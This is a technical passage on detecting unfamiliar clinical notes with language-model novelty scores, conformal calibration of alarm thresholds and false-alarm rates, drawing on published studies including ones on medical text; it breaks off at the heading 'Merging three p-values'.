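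Suppose pneumonia and heart failure are equally common. The findings in a note have a likelihood of 0.08 under pneumonia and 0.02 under heart failure, and the note's layout has a likelihood of 0.5 under both. The probability of pneumonia is then 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02), or 80%. If the hospital adopts a new template and the layout's likelihood drops to 0.001 under both, the probability of pneumonia is still 80%, but the likelihood of the whole note falls by a factor of 500.

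Arora and colleagues then tested this on real text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa as a classifier to measure confidence and GPT-2 as a language model to measure perplexity. Each model has about 110 million parameters. The table gives the AUROC for some of their pairs.

| In-distribution texts | OOD texts | Main shift | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most common news categories | 36 other categories | Semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 |
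| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | Semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.575 | 0.987 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from another domain (RTE) | Background | 0.787 | 0.946 |

Confidence did better on both semantic pairs, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs. Confidence was close to chance on the business reviews because the classifier was as accurate on them as on film reviews, and a well-calibrated model should be confident when it is right. In another pair, the classifier's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.0% on the OOD texts, and the AUROC of its confidence was 0.451, slightly below chance. Confidence did give some signal in the last row of the table, where the classifier's accuracy fell sharply.

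The models were tiny by present standards and the texts were not clinical. But the cancellation in the formula depends only on how cleanly background and semantic features separate, not on the size of the model. If a hospital changes its templates, perplexity should jump and confidence should change much less. If a new disease appears in notes that follow the old templates, confidence may detect it better than perplexity does.

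### The likelihood ratio corrects for difficult prose

One way to discount text that is simply hard to predict is to score it twice, with the fine-tuned model and with the base model from which developers made it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, define the novelty score as

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x).

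The score is low when fine-tuning on the reference corpus made the text much more predictable, and high when fine-tuning did not help. The invented example below compares a jargon-heavy note from the reference corpus with a plainly written text from outside it.

| | Normal note, heavy jargon | Off-topic text, plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood per token, tuned model | −2.8 | −2.4 |
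| Mean log-likelihood per token, base model | −4.0 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity, tuned model | 16 | 11 |
| Tuned minus base | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| Novelty score (base minus tuned) | −1.2 | +0.1 |

Perplexity wrongly ranks the jargon as more novel than the off-topic text, at 16 against 11. The ratio of the two models' likelihoods corrects the order. Fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of the jargon by 1.2 per token and slightly lowered that of the off-topic text, so the tuned model has evidently learned the jargon's kind of writing. The log of the ratio is the difference between the models' log-likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues put the base model's likelihood in the numerator, so their score has the opposite sign to the gain from tuning.

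Zhang and colleagues' published formula uses the likelihood of the whole text, so the score's magnitude grows with length. At −1.2 per token, a 20-token note scores −24 and a 400-token letter scores −480. The table uses per-token averages, which put both on the same scale.

The theoretical argument for a ratio comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If we knew the distribution of normal texts, p_in, and the distribution of OOD texts, p_out, the best possible test would use p_out(x)/p_in(x). We don't know p_out, and a detector that uses the likelihood alone in effect assumes that every string of characters is equally likely under it. But nearly all the OOD texts a hospital receives will be in human language, which a pretrained model roughly describes, so the model can stand in for p_out. Zhang and colleagues also note a problem with likelihood from computer vision, where models trained on one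 set of images sometimes gave higher likelihoods to images from a quite different set.

The paper tested the ratio with 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, as in-distribution text and film reviews from SST-2 as OOD text. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the ratio reached an AUROC of 1.000, against 0.008 for the likelihood alone. The likelihood therefore put nearly every pair of in-distribution and OOD texts in the wrong order. Length may explain much of this, because SST-2 consists of single sentences and newsgroup posts are usually longer. On the much longer film reviews from IMDB, the likelihood reached 0.755. In the paper's notation, the likelihood comes from the base model, so the comparison does not show how well the tuned model's perplexity would have done.

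These pairs were also easy, since an earlier method based on distances between RoBERTa embeddings scored 1.000 and 0.990 on the same two sets of film reviews. Another group had already tried the ratio on smaller models in 2022 and found it inferior to a different training method. Zhang and colleagues mainly added evidence that the ratio works better as models grow.

A short question, such as a patient's question of six words, provides little evidence for the ratio. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the tuned model answer first, then applied the ratio to combinations of question and answer. When they asked MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 tuned on mathematics problems, whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated that 60% of 50 states is 30 and answered 30. Such strange answers are easier to detect than the questions that prompted them, and the combined score was consistently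 better for some sets of short questions. The same method might detect out-of-distribution questions put to MentaLLaMA, which tied unrelated questions to mental health.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object in *Trust the Typical* that scoring with two models takes too much computation to be practical and that the method assumes the base model covers every anomaly. But a hospital with 1,000 notes a day would need 2,000 scoring passes and no generated text, which is a modest load compared with that of a public chatbot. Near OOD text is probably a bigger worry for a clinic. A model tuned on adult notes has also learned the abbreviations and clipped phrases that children's doctors use, so the note about the boy with croup could gain nearly as much from tuning as an adult note and pass as normal.

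### A general model can look better than it is

The ratio works only if fine-tuning makes normal notes more predictable. Danu and colleagues, who trained small models on cardiology text in seven languages, give one reason why measurements may not show this. A general model may put most of its probability on the most likely word, while a specialised model spreads it over several plausible medical terms.

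Suppose a note says "started on aspirin". The general model gave aspirin a probability of 0.6, and the specialised model gave 0.2 each to aspirin and four other heart drugs. The specialised model may model cardiology better, but it has the higher perplexity on this word. Danu and colleagues, writing about how to compare models, conclude that perplexity might spuriously favour general-purpose models over specialised ones. The effect would also carry over to the likelihood ratio used for alarms. The log ratio for "aspirin" is log(0.6/0.2), or about +1.1, which pushes a normal note towards an alarm.

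Danu and colleagues' Dutch results are consistent with this warning but don't prove it. They used pseudo-perplexity, which hides one token at a time and measures how well the model recovers it from the rest. On invented cardiology documents, RobBERT-2023, a general Dutch model, had a median of 12.7 with one of their two methods, and MedRoBERTa.nl, a model trained on Dutch health records, had 44.7. When they scored only the medical terms, the figures were 55.4 and 65.2, so most of the general model's advantage came from ordinary words. Restricting the score to medical terms is also a reasonable precaution for a detector, though they identified the terms with an automatic tool that makes mistakes.

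A lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a task, either. Further training on cardiology text cut the models' pseudo-perplexity by a factor of up to eight, but their accuracy in marking diseases, symptoms, procedures and drugs changed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Distance from the reference notes

A model represents a text internally as vectors (lists of numbers) called embeddings. Similar texts tend to have similar embeddings, so a detector can measure how far a new note lies from the notes in the reference corpus. This requires access to the model's internals. A hospital that uses a closed model can run a separate open encoder on the same notes, but the score then measures how unusual a note is based on the encoder's embeddings rather than the closed model's.

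For the Mahalanobis distance, the detector first averages the token vectors of each reference note into one vector. It then calculates the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. A new note with the average vector z̄ gets the score

d² = (z̄ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z̄ − μ).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences that are common among normal notes. Suppose the vectors have two independent features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A note that differs from the mean by 2 on only the first feature gets a score of 2²/4 = 1. The same difference on only the second feature would give a score of 2²/0.25 = 16.

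The formula assumes that normal notes form a single oval cloud, and it can fail when they do not. If the corpus has eye letters at −5 on a line and knee letters at +5, the mean is 0, so a text at 0 gets the lowest possible score even though no reference letter is near it. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by measuring the distance from the new note to its k-th closest reference note. The text at 0 would score 5, while a normal eye letter would score close to 0. A single misdirected veterinary letter in the corpus is enough to make the next one look normal when k = 1, but not when k = 5.

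In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested distances on Meta's first LLaMA models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters, before any fine-tuning. They used the vector of each text's last token. When the OOD texts came from a different domain, both the Mahalanobis distance and the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, had AUROCs of at least 0.99. Confidence had AUROCs from 0.441 to 0.939 on the same data, but it was at a disadvantage because the models had not yet been trained to answer with the class names.

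Near-OOD text was harder to detect. Liu and colleagues split customer banking requests by type, treating half of the types as normal and the rest as OOD. Using the Mahalanobis distance, the 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.896 and the 65-billion-parameter model had 0.951. When the threshold was set to pass 95% of normal requests, the smaller model missed 57% of the OOD requests and the larger one missed 26%. Fine-tuning improved near-OOD detection considerably.

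Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to the shape of the embedding space. In older models such as BERT, the vectors lie in a narrow cone, so the angle between any two of them is small and carries little information. LLaMA's vectors point in many more directions, so the angles between them are more informative.

Later results were less encouraging than those of 2023. Hofmann and colleagues used PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles, and treated articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as OOD. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.69. This does not contradict the LLaMA study, because PEGASUS is a smaller model of a different type, but the two collections of news stories resemble each other much more than the pairs on which distances had looked almost perfect. Ganguly and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning broke up a pretrained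 model's clusters and left gaps where OOD texts could go undetected. Liu and colleagues found this less of a problem when they trained the model to write out the class name instead of adding a separate classifier. The safest approach is to test distances from both the base and the tuned model on held-out notes.

### Pooling tokens without losing the odd ones

Averaging a text's token vectors can erase what makes the text unusual. Hofmann and colleagues show this with a toy example. Each normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so the Mahalanobis distance cannot separate them. In a discharge letter, averaging could likewise hide two alarming sentences among 60 routine ones.

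AP-OOD, the method that Hofmann and colleagues published in February 2026, replaces the plain average with attention pooling. It learns a set of vectors w_j, and for each of them it gives the tokens z_1, …, z_S of a text different weights:

z̄_j = Σ_s a_s z_s, with a_s = exp(β w_jᵀz_s) / Σ_t exp(β w_jᵀz_t).

A token gets more weight the better it matches w_j, and β controls how strong the preference is. AP-OOD pools all the tokens in the reference corpus in the same way to obtain μ_j, and then adds up the squared differences:

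d² = Σ_j (w_jᵀz̄_j − w_jᵀμ_j)².

If β is 0, all tokens count equally. If there are also as many vectors w_j as embedding dimensions, the result is again the Mahalanobis distance.

In the toy example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The two tokens of a normal text have dot products of 2 and −2 with w, so their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the pooled value is about 1.93. The corpus has the same pooled value, so the text's distance from the corpus is 0. Both tokens of an OOD text have a dot product of 0 with w, so the pooled value is 0 and the squared distance is about 3.7. Training chooses the vectors so that normal texts get small distances, and an extra term in the objective stops the vectors from shrinking to zero. Training does not change the language model.

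Hofmann and colleagues use the version of FPR95 that counts missed OOD texts. AP-OOD reduced it to 12.9% on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, from 74.2% for the best earlier method they tested. The gains were much smaller on translation. When they gave medical sentences to an English–French model trained on other text, AP-OOD missed about 62% and the Mahalanobis distance about 67%. The summarisation results may therefore not carry over to clinical use.

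The experiments also suggest that perplexity is more useful when the range of acceptable outputs is narrow. Hofmann and colleagues calculated it on the model's output and found it competitive for translation but poor for summarisation. A sentence has a limited number of correct translations, so high perplexity suggests an unfamiliar input. But a hospital stay can be summarised in many acceptable ways, and a summary's perplexity may be high simply because the model could have phrased it differently.

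Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD on 100,000 normal texts, more than many hospital departments could supply. Developers can add examples of unusual texts, and adding more improved detection. But these examples influence where the boundary between normal and unusual text falls, and they may not resemble the unusual texts that arrive later. Hofmann and colleagues also say that good results on particular datasets may not indicate a general ability to detect OOD text.

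### Modelling the typical region

If a vector's 1,024 features vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1, the vector nearly always lies about 32 units from the centre, because √1,024 = 32. The density is highest at the centre, but hardly any vectors fall there. A vector very close to the average is therefore suspicious, and a detector that flags only large distances or low likelihoods will miss it. In *Trust the Typical*, also from February 2026, Ganguly and colleagues found that the embeddings of 10,000 harmless prompts formed a hollow shell of this kind.

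T3 is meant to catch harmful prompts to a chatbot, but it is trained only on harmless ones. Three encoders each turn a text into a unit vector. For each encoder, T3 then calculates four features from neighbourhoods. A text's neighbourhood is the smallest ball centred on its vector that contains its k nearest neighbours.

- Precision is 1 if the new text falls inside the neighbourhood of at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.
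- Density counts how many reference neighbourhoods contain the new text, with a correction for k and the size of the corpus.
- Recall is the share of reference texts that fall inside the new text's own neighbourhood.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one reference text falls inside that neighbourhood, and 0 otherwise.

This gives 12 numbers per text. A standard statistical model, fitted to the same 12 numbers for normal texts, converts them into a novelty score. For recall and coverage, the neighbourhood of a new text depends on the other new texts in the batch. A hospital using T3 on single notes would therefore need to keep a batch of recent notes for comparison, and the same note could score differently on another day.

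Ganguly and colleagues used about 40,000 harmless prompts as the reference corpus. On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts at the threshold that caught 95% of the offensive posts. They compare this with 75.2% for what they call the best baseline, but their results also show a lower rate of 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial moderation service. On a second set, Davidson, T3's rate was 3.5%. They highlight a comparison with 61.7%, but Perspective API's rate was 10.7%. Perspective API did slightly better than T3 on a third set, Civil Comments. T3 still improves on the baselines on most of the toxicity sets, but by less than the highlighted comparisons suggest.

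T3 was much weaker on some other tests, including XSTest, which measures responses to tricky prompts. Its AUROC there was 0.68 with one statistical model and 0.58 with the other. T3 scored above 0.99 on prompts that break rules about computer code, but the harmful prompts came from a specialised collection and the harmless ones from general-purpose collections, so it may have detected the subject or format instead of the harm.

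This objection matters less in a hospital, which would want a novelty score to recognise an unfamiliar subject or format. T3 also reached an AUROC of roughly 0.90 with about 1,000 normal texts, far fewer than AP-OOD used. But Ganguly and colleagues built T3 to separate harmless prompts from harmful ones. A clinic's near-OOD notes, such as a note about a child among notes about adults, may differ from the reference corpus much less than an insult differs from a cooking question.

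## How is the alarm threshold set, and how many alarms are false?

A novelty score has no natural scale. A perplexity of 16 may be ordinary in one department and extreme in another, so a hospital can't decide from the number alone whether to raise an alarm. Conformal calibration solves this by comparing a new note's score with the scores of normal notes that the hospital has set aside. It works with confidence, perplexity, distance or any other score, and it needs no examples of OOD text.

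### From a score to an alarm

1. Build the detector from the reference corpus, then freeze it.
2. Score n normal notes that played no part in building the detector. These notes are the calibration set, and their scores are s_1, …, s_n.
3. Score the new note x and compute p(x) = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1).
4. Flag the note if p(x) is at or below a chosen level α, such as 5%.

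For example, an eye clinic might have 99 calibration letters. If a new letter scores 7.2 and three of the 99 score at least that high, then p = (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04, and the detector flags the letter at the 5% level. If five had scored that high, p would be 0.06 and the letter would pass. With 99 calibration letters, the detector therefore flags any new letter that scores above the fifth-highest of them.

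This limits false alarms if a normal new letter and the other 99 are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new letter's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The detector flags the letter only if its score ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/100. For any n, the false alarm rate is at most α.

The argument holds even for a poor detector. One that gave every note a random score would also have a false alarm rate of 5%, but it would catch only 5% of OOD notes. A p of 0.04 means that roughly 4% of normal notes look at least this strange, not that the note has a 4% chance of being normal.

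Tied scores push the false alarm rate below α, sometimes greatly reducing detection. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to phishing and spam emails, with 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and α at 1%. They asked two general-purpose models for the probability that each email was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, so moving the threshold by one step could change whether a large block of emails was flagged.

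With an ordinary threshold tuned on a separate validation set, Claude wrongly flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails, against a target of 1%. Conformal calibration cut this to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, but the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. A hospital that asks a chatbot to rate a note's strangeness from 0 to 10 could have the same problem. Averaging several randomised ratings gives finer scores. When Bista and colleagues averaged three randomised runs of GPT-4o instead of using one, the share caught rose from 28.5% to 73.2% at nearly the same false alarm rate.

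### What breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that new normal notes are exchangeable with the calibration notes, and ordinary features of hospital data break this assumption. A calibration set from July doesn't represent notes written in January. Sixty daily notes on one long-stay patient are not independent examples. If reviewers confirmed as normal only the notes that were easy to judge, the calibration scores will be too low and the detector will raise too many alarms.

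Bista and colleagues give an upper bound of α + ε on the false alarm rate in such cases. Here ε is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration notes and new normal notes, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. A new template that changes 10% of normal notes could therefore raise a 5% limit to as much as 15%. The bound is of limited practical use because a hospital rarely knows ε.

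Exchangeability can also fail when the notes stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models at different settings of quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision) and temperature (the randomness of its output). Changing these settings after calibration altered the distribution of scores, and tests that used the same settings as calibration substantially overstated reliability. A hospital should rescore its calibration notes after every change to the scoring model, even one that seems purely technical.

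OOD texts hidden in the calibration set cause the opposite error. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why they make conformal p-values too cautious. If three of the clinic's 99 letters are really veterinary letters with very high scores, they take up three of the top places. A normal letter then sets off an alarm only if at most one of the 96 genuine letters scores at least as high. The probability of this is 2/97, or about 2%. The clinic gets fewer false alarms than it planned for but also misses more OOD letters.

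Gupta and colleagues checked the bound on the two medical models they had questioned outside their fields, using p-values merged across three layers. The false alarm rate stayed within every limit from 0 to 50% for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded the higher limits for MentaLLaMA. They attribute the excess to calibration data that did not represent the training data well enough. A hospital would normally choose a low limit, where the bound mostly held, but the MentaLLaMA result shows that a formal guarantee still needs checking on real texts.

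### How much can 99 letters guarantee?

With 99 calibration letters, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, even for a new letter stranger than all of them, so a clinic that wanted a false alarm rate of 0.5% would never get an alarm. In general, a detector needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration letters to flag anything at level α, or 999 for a level of 0.1%.

The 5% bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. The clinic has just one set, and if those 99 letters happen to be unusually plain, the threshold will be too low for as long as the clinic uses them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that, when scores have no ties, the false alarm rate for a particular calibration set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

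For 99 calibration letters at the 5% level, the true false alarm rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution. Its mean is 5% and its standard deviation is √[5 × 95/(100² × 101)], or about 2.2 percentage points. Roughly one clinic in ten would have a true false alarm rate above 8%, and its staff could not tell this from the calibration scores.

| Calibration notes | Smallest p | Standard deviation at the 5% level | Standard deviation at the 1% level |
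|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 2.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |

A lower target false-alarm rate needs more calibration data, because the actual rate varies more relative to the target. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 calibration texts, a detector set to 1% could quite possibly have a false-alarm rate above 1.5%.

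A clinic that can't collect more letters can use a stricter threshold. If it flags a text only when p is at most 0.02, its false-alarm rate follows Beta(2, 98), and the chance that the rate exceeds 5% is about 4%. Bates and colleagues offer a correction that covers every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration texts, it raises a p of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p from 0.001 to about 0.0046. The corrected values are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets. Both methods make the detector miss more OOD texts.

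### Most alarms can be wrong

The false alarm rate is the share of normal notes that a detector flags, but the staff who answer alarms care about the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a hospital produces 2,000 notes a day, 1% of them are OOD, and its detector catches 95% of the OOD notes with a false alarm rate of 5%. The detector flags 19 of the 20 OOD notes and 99 of the 1,980 normal notes, so only 19 of its 118 alarms, or 16%, are correct.

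If π is the share of notes that are OOD, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

If the scores of normal and OOD notes follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of OOD notes at a false alarm rate of 5% has an AUROC of 0.99, which would look excellent in a research paper. In the table, the two curves stay the same, and only the threshold and the share of OOD notes change.

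| False alarm rate | OOD notes caught | Alarms right if 0.1% of notes are OOD | If 1% are | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 2% | 16% | 68% |
| 1% | 83% | 8% | 46% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 37% | 85% | 98% |

Every cell has the same AUROC, because AUROC depends on neither the threshold nor the number of OOD notes. The hospital has to choose a threshold (the row), even though the number of OOD notes (the column) may change without warning. At 1% OOD, moving from the first row to the second cuts false alarms from 99 a day to about 20 but misses two or three more OOD notes.

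Bista and colleagues saw the same effect with emails. A fine-tuned BERT classifier with an ordinary threshold had a false alarm rate of 0.8%. In a test where about half the emails were bad, 99.2% of its alarms were right. When they reduced the share of bad emails to 2%, only 70.7% of alarms were right. Conformal calibration raised this to 77.6% by cutting false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails.

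AUROC also averages over thresholds that no hospital would use, so it can rank detectors in the wrong order. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared detectors of requests that an automated service does not support. In one of their tests, on travel requests, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.920, against 0.912 for plain confidence. But at the threshold that caught 95% of OOD requests, the energy score rejected 48.5% of normal requests, compared with 41.0% for confidence. In the hospital above, a false alarm rate of 48.5% would produce 960 false alarms a day alongside 19 true ones.

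A hospital seldom knows in advance what share of its notes is OOD. It can estimate what share of alarms is correct by having staff review a random sample of flagged notes. Estimating how many OOD notes the detector misses is much harder, because very few unflagged notes are OOD (only one of 1,882 in the example).

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Bista and colleagues vary the response with the p-value, from analyst review at p ≤ 0.10 to automatic blocking at p ≤ 0.005. A hospital could similarly mark a model's output as untested at 5% and withhold it only at 0.5%. The bound on false alarms at each level then covers that response and all stricter ones combined.

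### Limiting the share of false alarms directly

Another approach is to set a target, q, for the share of alarms that are false, known as the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applies this target to a batch of m notes. It sorts their p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k notes with the smallest p-values.

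With 2,000 notes and a target of 20%, the procedure can flag k notes only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most k/10,000. Flagging 20 notes therefore requires 20 p-values at or below 0.002, which takes at least 499 calibration notes. Flagging just one note requires a p-value at or below 0.0001, which takes at least 9,999. The hospital also has to wait for the whole batch, so the procedure suits an overnight review better than a chatbot that must answer at once.

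*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that all the p-values in a batch depend on each other because they use the same calibration set. An unlucky set makes them all too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure's guarantee still holds, though again only on average over calibration sets. The dependence invalidates other methods, such as Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to judge whether a batch contains any outliers and assumes that the p-values are independent. With large samples and a batch three times the size of the calibration set, its false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

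### A 5% rate overall, 43% for some patients

A conformal bound limits the false-alarm rate across all normal notes, but the rate in a small group can be much higher. Suppose a hospital's detector has a 5% target and checks 2,000 normal notes, 1,900 in English and 100 in Spanish. If it flags 57 English notes (3%) and 43 Spanish notes (43%), the overall rate is 5% and the detector meets its target. But if the system withholds the model's answer whenever there is an alarm, patients with Spanish notes lose that answer about 14 times as often. The same can happen to patients in a rare specialty or those whose illnesses produce unusual notes.

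Group-wise calibration compares each note only with calibration notes from its own group. For a group g with n_g calibration notes,

p_g(x) = (1 + the number of scores in g at least as high as s(x)) / (n_g + 1).

The ranking argument still holds within each group if new normal notes are exchangeable with that group's calibration notes. At the 5% level, the detector would now flag about 95 English notes and five Spanish ones. The total is still 100, but a normal note in either language has a 5% chance of being flagged.

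Separate thresholds require many calibration notes for each group. At 100 Spanish notes a day, the hospital could collect 999 calibration notes in ten days. A specialty that writes two notes a day would need 500 days, by which time its earliest notes may be out of date. Four languages, 25 specialties and three age bands combine to make 300 groups, which would require nearly 30,000 calibration notes even at 99 each. With only 99 notes per group, about 28 of the 300 groups would by chance have a false alarm rate above 8%.

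The detector may also miss more OOD notes in the groups that it used to flag too often. Cutting the false alarm rate for Spanish notes from 43% to 5% means raising their threshold, which makes a misdirected Spanish letter more likely to pass. Adding Spanish notes to the reference corpus is a better remedy if it lowers the scores of normal Spanish notes but not those of OOD ones. A reasonable compromise is to calibrate a few large groups separately, pool the rest and measure the false alarm rate of every group that staff have reason to worry about.

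### Thresholds on drug labels and radiology reports

Two studies from 2026 show what happens when a threshold set on one kind of medical text is applied to another. Both are about detecting a model's errors rather than unfamiliar notes, but that also requires choosing a cut-off on a score.

In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 pick out drugs, conditions, side effects and other items from 1,000 US drug labels. They also had GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick pick out body parts and findings from 100 chest X-ray reports. Their system accepts an item if the model's confidence is high enough and otherwise sends it to a person. They set the threshold to limit the share of errors among accepted items, which is not the same as limiting false alarms.

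Only 2.3% of the drug-label items were wrong, so a single threshold for all sections could accept every item and still meet a 5% limit on errors. Using a separate threshold for each section gave very different results.

| Section of the drug label | Lowest confidence accepted | Items sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 0.479 | 0% |
| Contraindications | above 0.999 | 41.5% |
| Drug interactions | above 0.999 | 59.8% |
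| Use in children | none high enough | 100% |

Only 74.3% of the items in the section on children were correct. The overall threshold would have let all those errors through, because the section contained fewer than 2% of all items.

The X-ray reports were harder, and no threshold could meet a 5% error limit for either model. At a 10% limit, the system sent 19.6% of Llama's items and 59.3% of GPT-4.1's to a person, although the two models were about equally accurate. Only 87.0% and 87.6% of the accepted items were correct, short of the 90% the method was supposed to guarantee. Shrestha and Kim use the lowest threshold that meets the limit on the calibration data, with no margin for chance, so some shortfalls are to be expected.

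They emphasise that GPT-4.1 was generally less confident than it should have been on drug labels and too confident on X-ray reports. Part of this difference may come from how the items were marked. Another language model judged whether the drug-label items were supported, while an X-ray item counted as correct only if it exactly matched a physician's annotation in both wording and category. Stricter marking makes any model look more overconfident. The differences between sections of the drug labels are more convincing because the same judge marked them all.

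### Thresholds on constructed and real AI notes

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested ways to find missing information in notes that AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. The lead author works for Composo, an evaluation company. The team built a benchmark by removing one known fact at a time from notes they had checked for completeness. They then tried their detectors on 261 notes from three commercial scribes without changing the thresholds. A panel of language models had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found nothing wrong with the other 174.

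One detector lists the facts in the consultation, checks each against the note and raises an alarm if a critical one is missing. The other uses a single prompt to score the note from 0 to 10 and raises an alarm for any score below 10.

| Detector | Notes | Omission notes caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact by fact | Benchmark | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact by fact | Real | 51.7% | 22.4% |
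| Single prompt | Benchmark | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Single prompt | Real | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both detectors caught more omissions on the real notes, but their false alarm rates rose seven- or eightfold. The real notes were less complete throughout. The first detector judged that they were missing 2.0 facts on average, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark. At least 90% of complete benchmark notes got a perfect 10 from the single prompt, so "below 10" was a sensible cut-off there, but only 55.8% of the real notes with no known fault got a 10.

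Resetting the threshold helped. When Fox and colleagues raised an alarm only for scores below 8, the single prompt caught 32.2% of omission notes with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. This result is probably a little optimistic, because they chose and tested the new threshold on the same notes. One threshold also may not suit every scribe. With the original threshold, the false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a hospital that changes its scribe would have to calibrate again.

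The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common omissions are. The single prompt raised 74 correct alarms and 77 false ones, so 49% were correct. But the test set had one omission note for every two clean ones, while the larger collection it came from had 87 for every 388. If the prompt flagged the same share of each kind of note at that ratio, only about 30% of its alarms would be correct.

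The false alarm rates on real notes are upper limits, since some of the 174 notes treated as clean may have had omissions that the panel missed. In a related experiment, the share of notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5% depending on the reviewers' instructions. Before a hospital calibrates on its own notes, it has to decide how notes will be judged clean, because that decision determines what its false alarm rate means.

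## How well do detectors work on medical and other specialised text?

Conformal calibration limits false alarms, but the number of OOD texts a detector catches depends on its novelty score. In November 2025, Gupta and colleagues published a test of their own score, Polysemantic Dropout, at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. They tested it on EYE-LLaMA and MentaLLaMA, the two specialised models that answered so poorly outside their fields.

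### Switching off neurons until the answer changes

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts (polysemanticity), and the model spreads each concept over many neurons. Switching off a few neurons may leave an answer intact because others carry the same information. Gupta and colleagues hypothesised that a specialised model has more of this redundancy for questions in its own field. They define a layer's dropout tolerance as the smallest fraction of its neurons that, when switched off, changes the model's answer. The novelty score is 1 minus the dropout tolerance, so an easily changed answer counts as a sign of an unfamiliar question.

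1. The model answers the question normally.
2. In layer 7, the program lists the 30 neurons that were most active at the last token of the answer.
3. It switches off five of them and has the model answer again.
4. GPT-4o judges whether the new answer means the same as the original. If it does, the program switches off five more neurons, up to the limit of 30.
5. Once the answer changes, the number of neurons switched off gives the layer's novelty score. Comparing this with the scores of calibration questions gives a p-value.
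6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 for layers 15 and 22 and merges the three p-values.

The paper's main text lists GPT-4o as the judge, but its appendix lists the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Gupta and colleagues chose the three layers to represent early, middle and late stages of the model's processing.

Suppose EYE-LLaMA gives glaucoma as the likely diagnosis, gives the same answer with 10 neurons switched off, but changes it to cataract with 15 off. If the layer has 4,096 neurons, the dropout tolerance is 15/4,096, or 0.37%, and the novelty score is 0.9963. A conformal p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that the differences between them are tiny. But the count rises in steps of five, so each layer can produce at most six different scores, and many questions will have the same score.

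These ties could make low false alarm limits unusable. In a check on layer 15 with some of EYE-LLaMA's own questions, 59% of answers changed within the first 10 neurons. If half of those changed at the first step, about 30% of normal questions would share the highest possible novelty score, and no question could get a p-value much below 0.3 in that layer. A detector with this problem can have a good AUROC but never raise an alarm at a 5% limit.

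Turning off up to 30 neurons in a layer changed 91% of EYE-LLaMA's calibration answers for layer 7, 74% for layer 15 and 56% for layer 22. If an answer never changes in a layer, the method leaves that layer out of the merged p-value. If it never changes in any of the three layers, which happened for 3% of EYE-LLaMA's questions, the method treats the question as in-distribution.

### Merging three p-values

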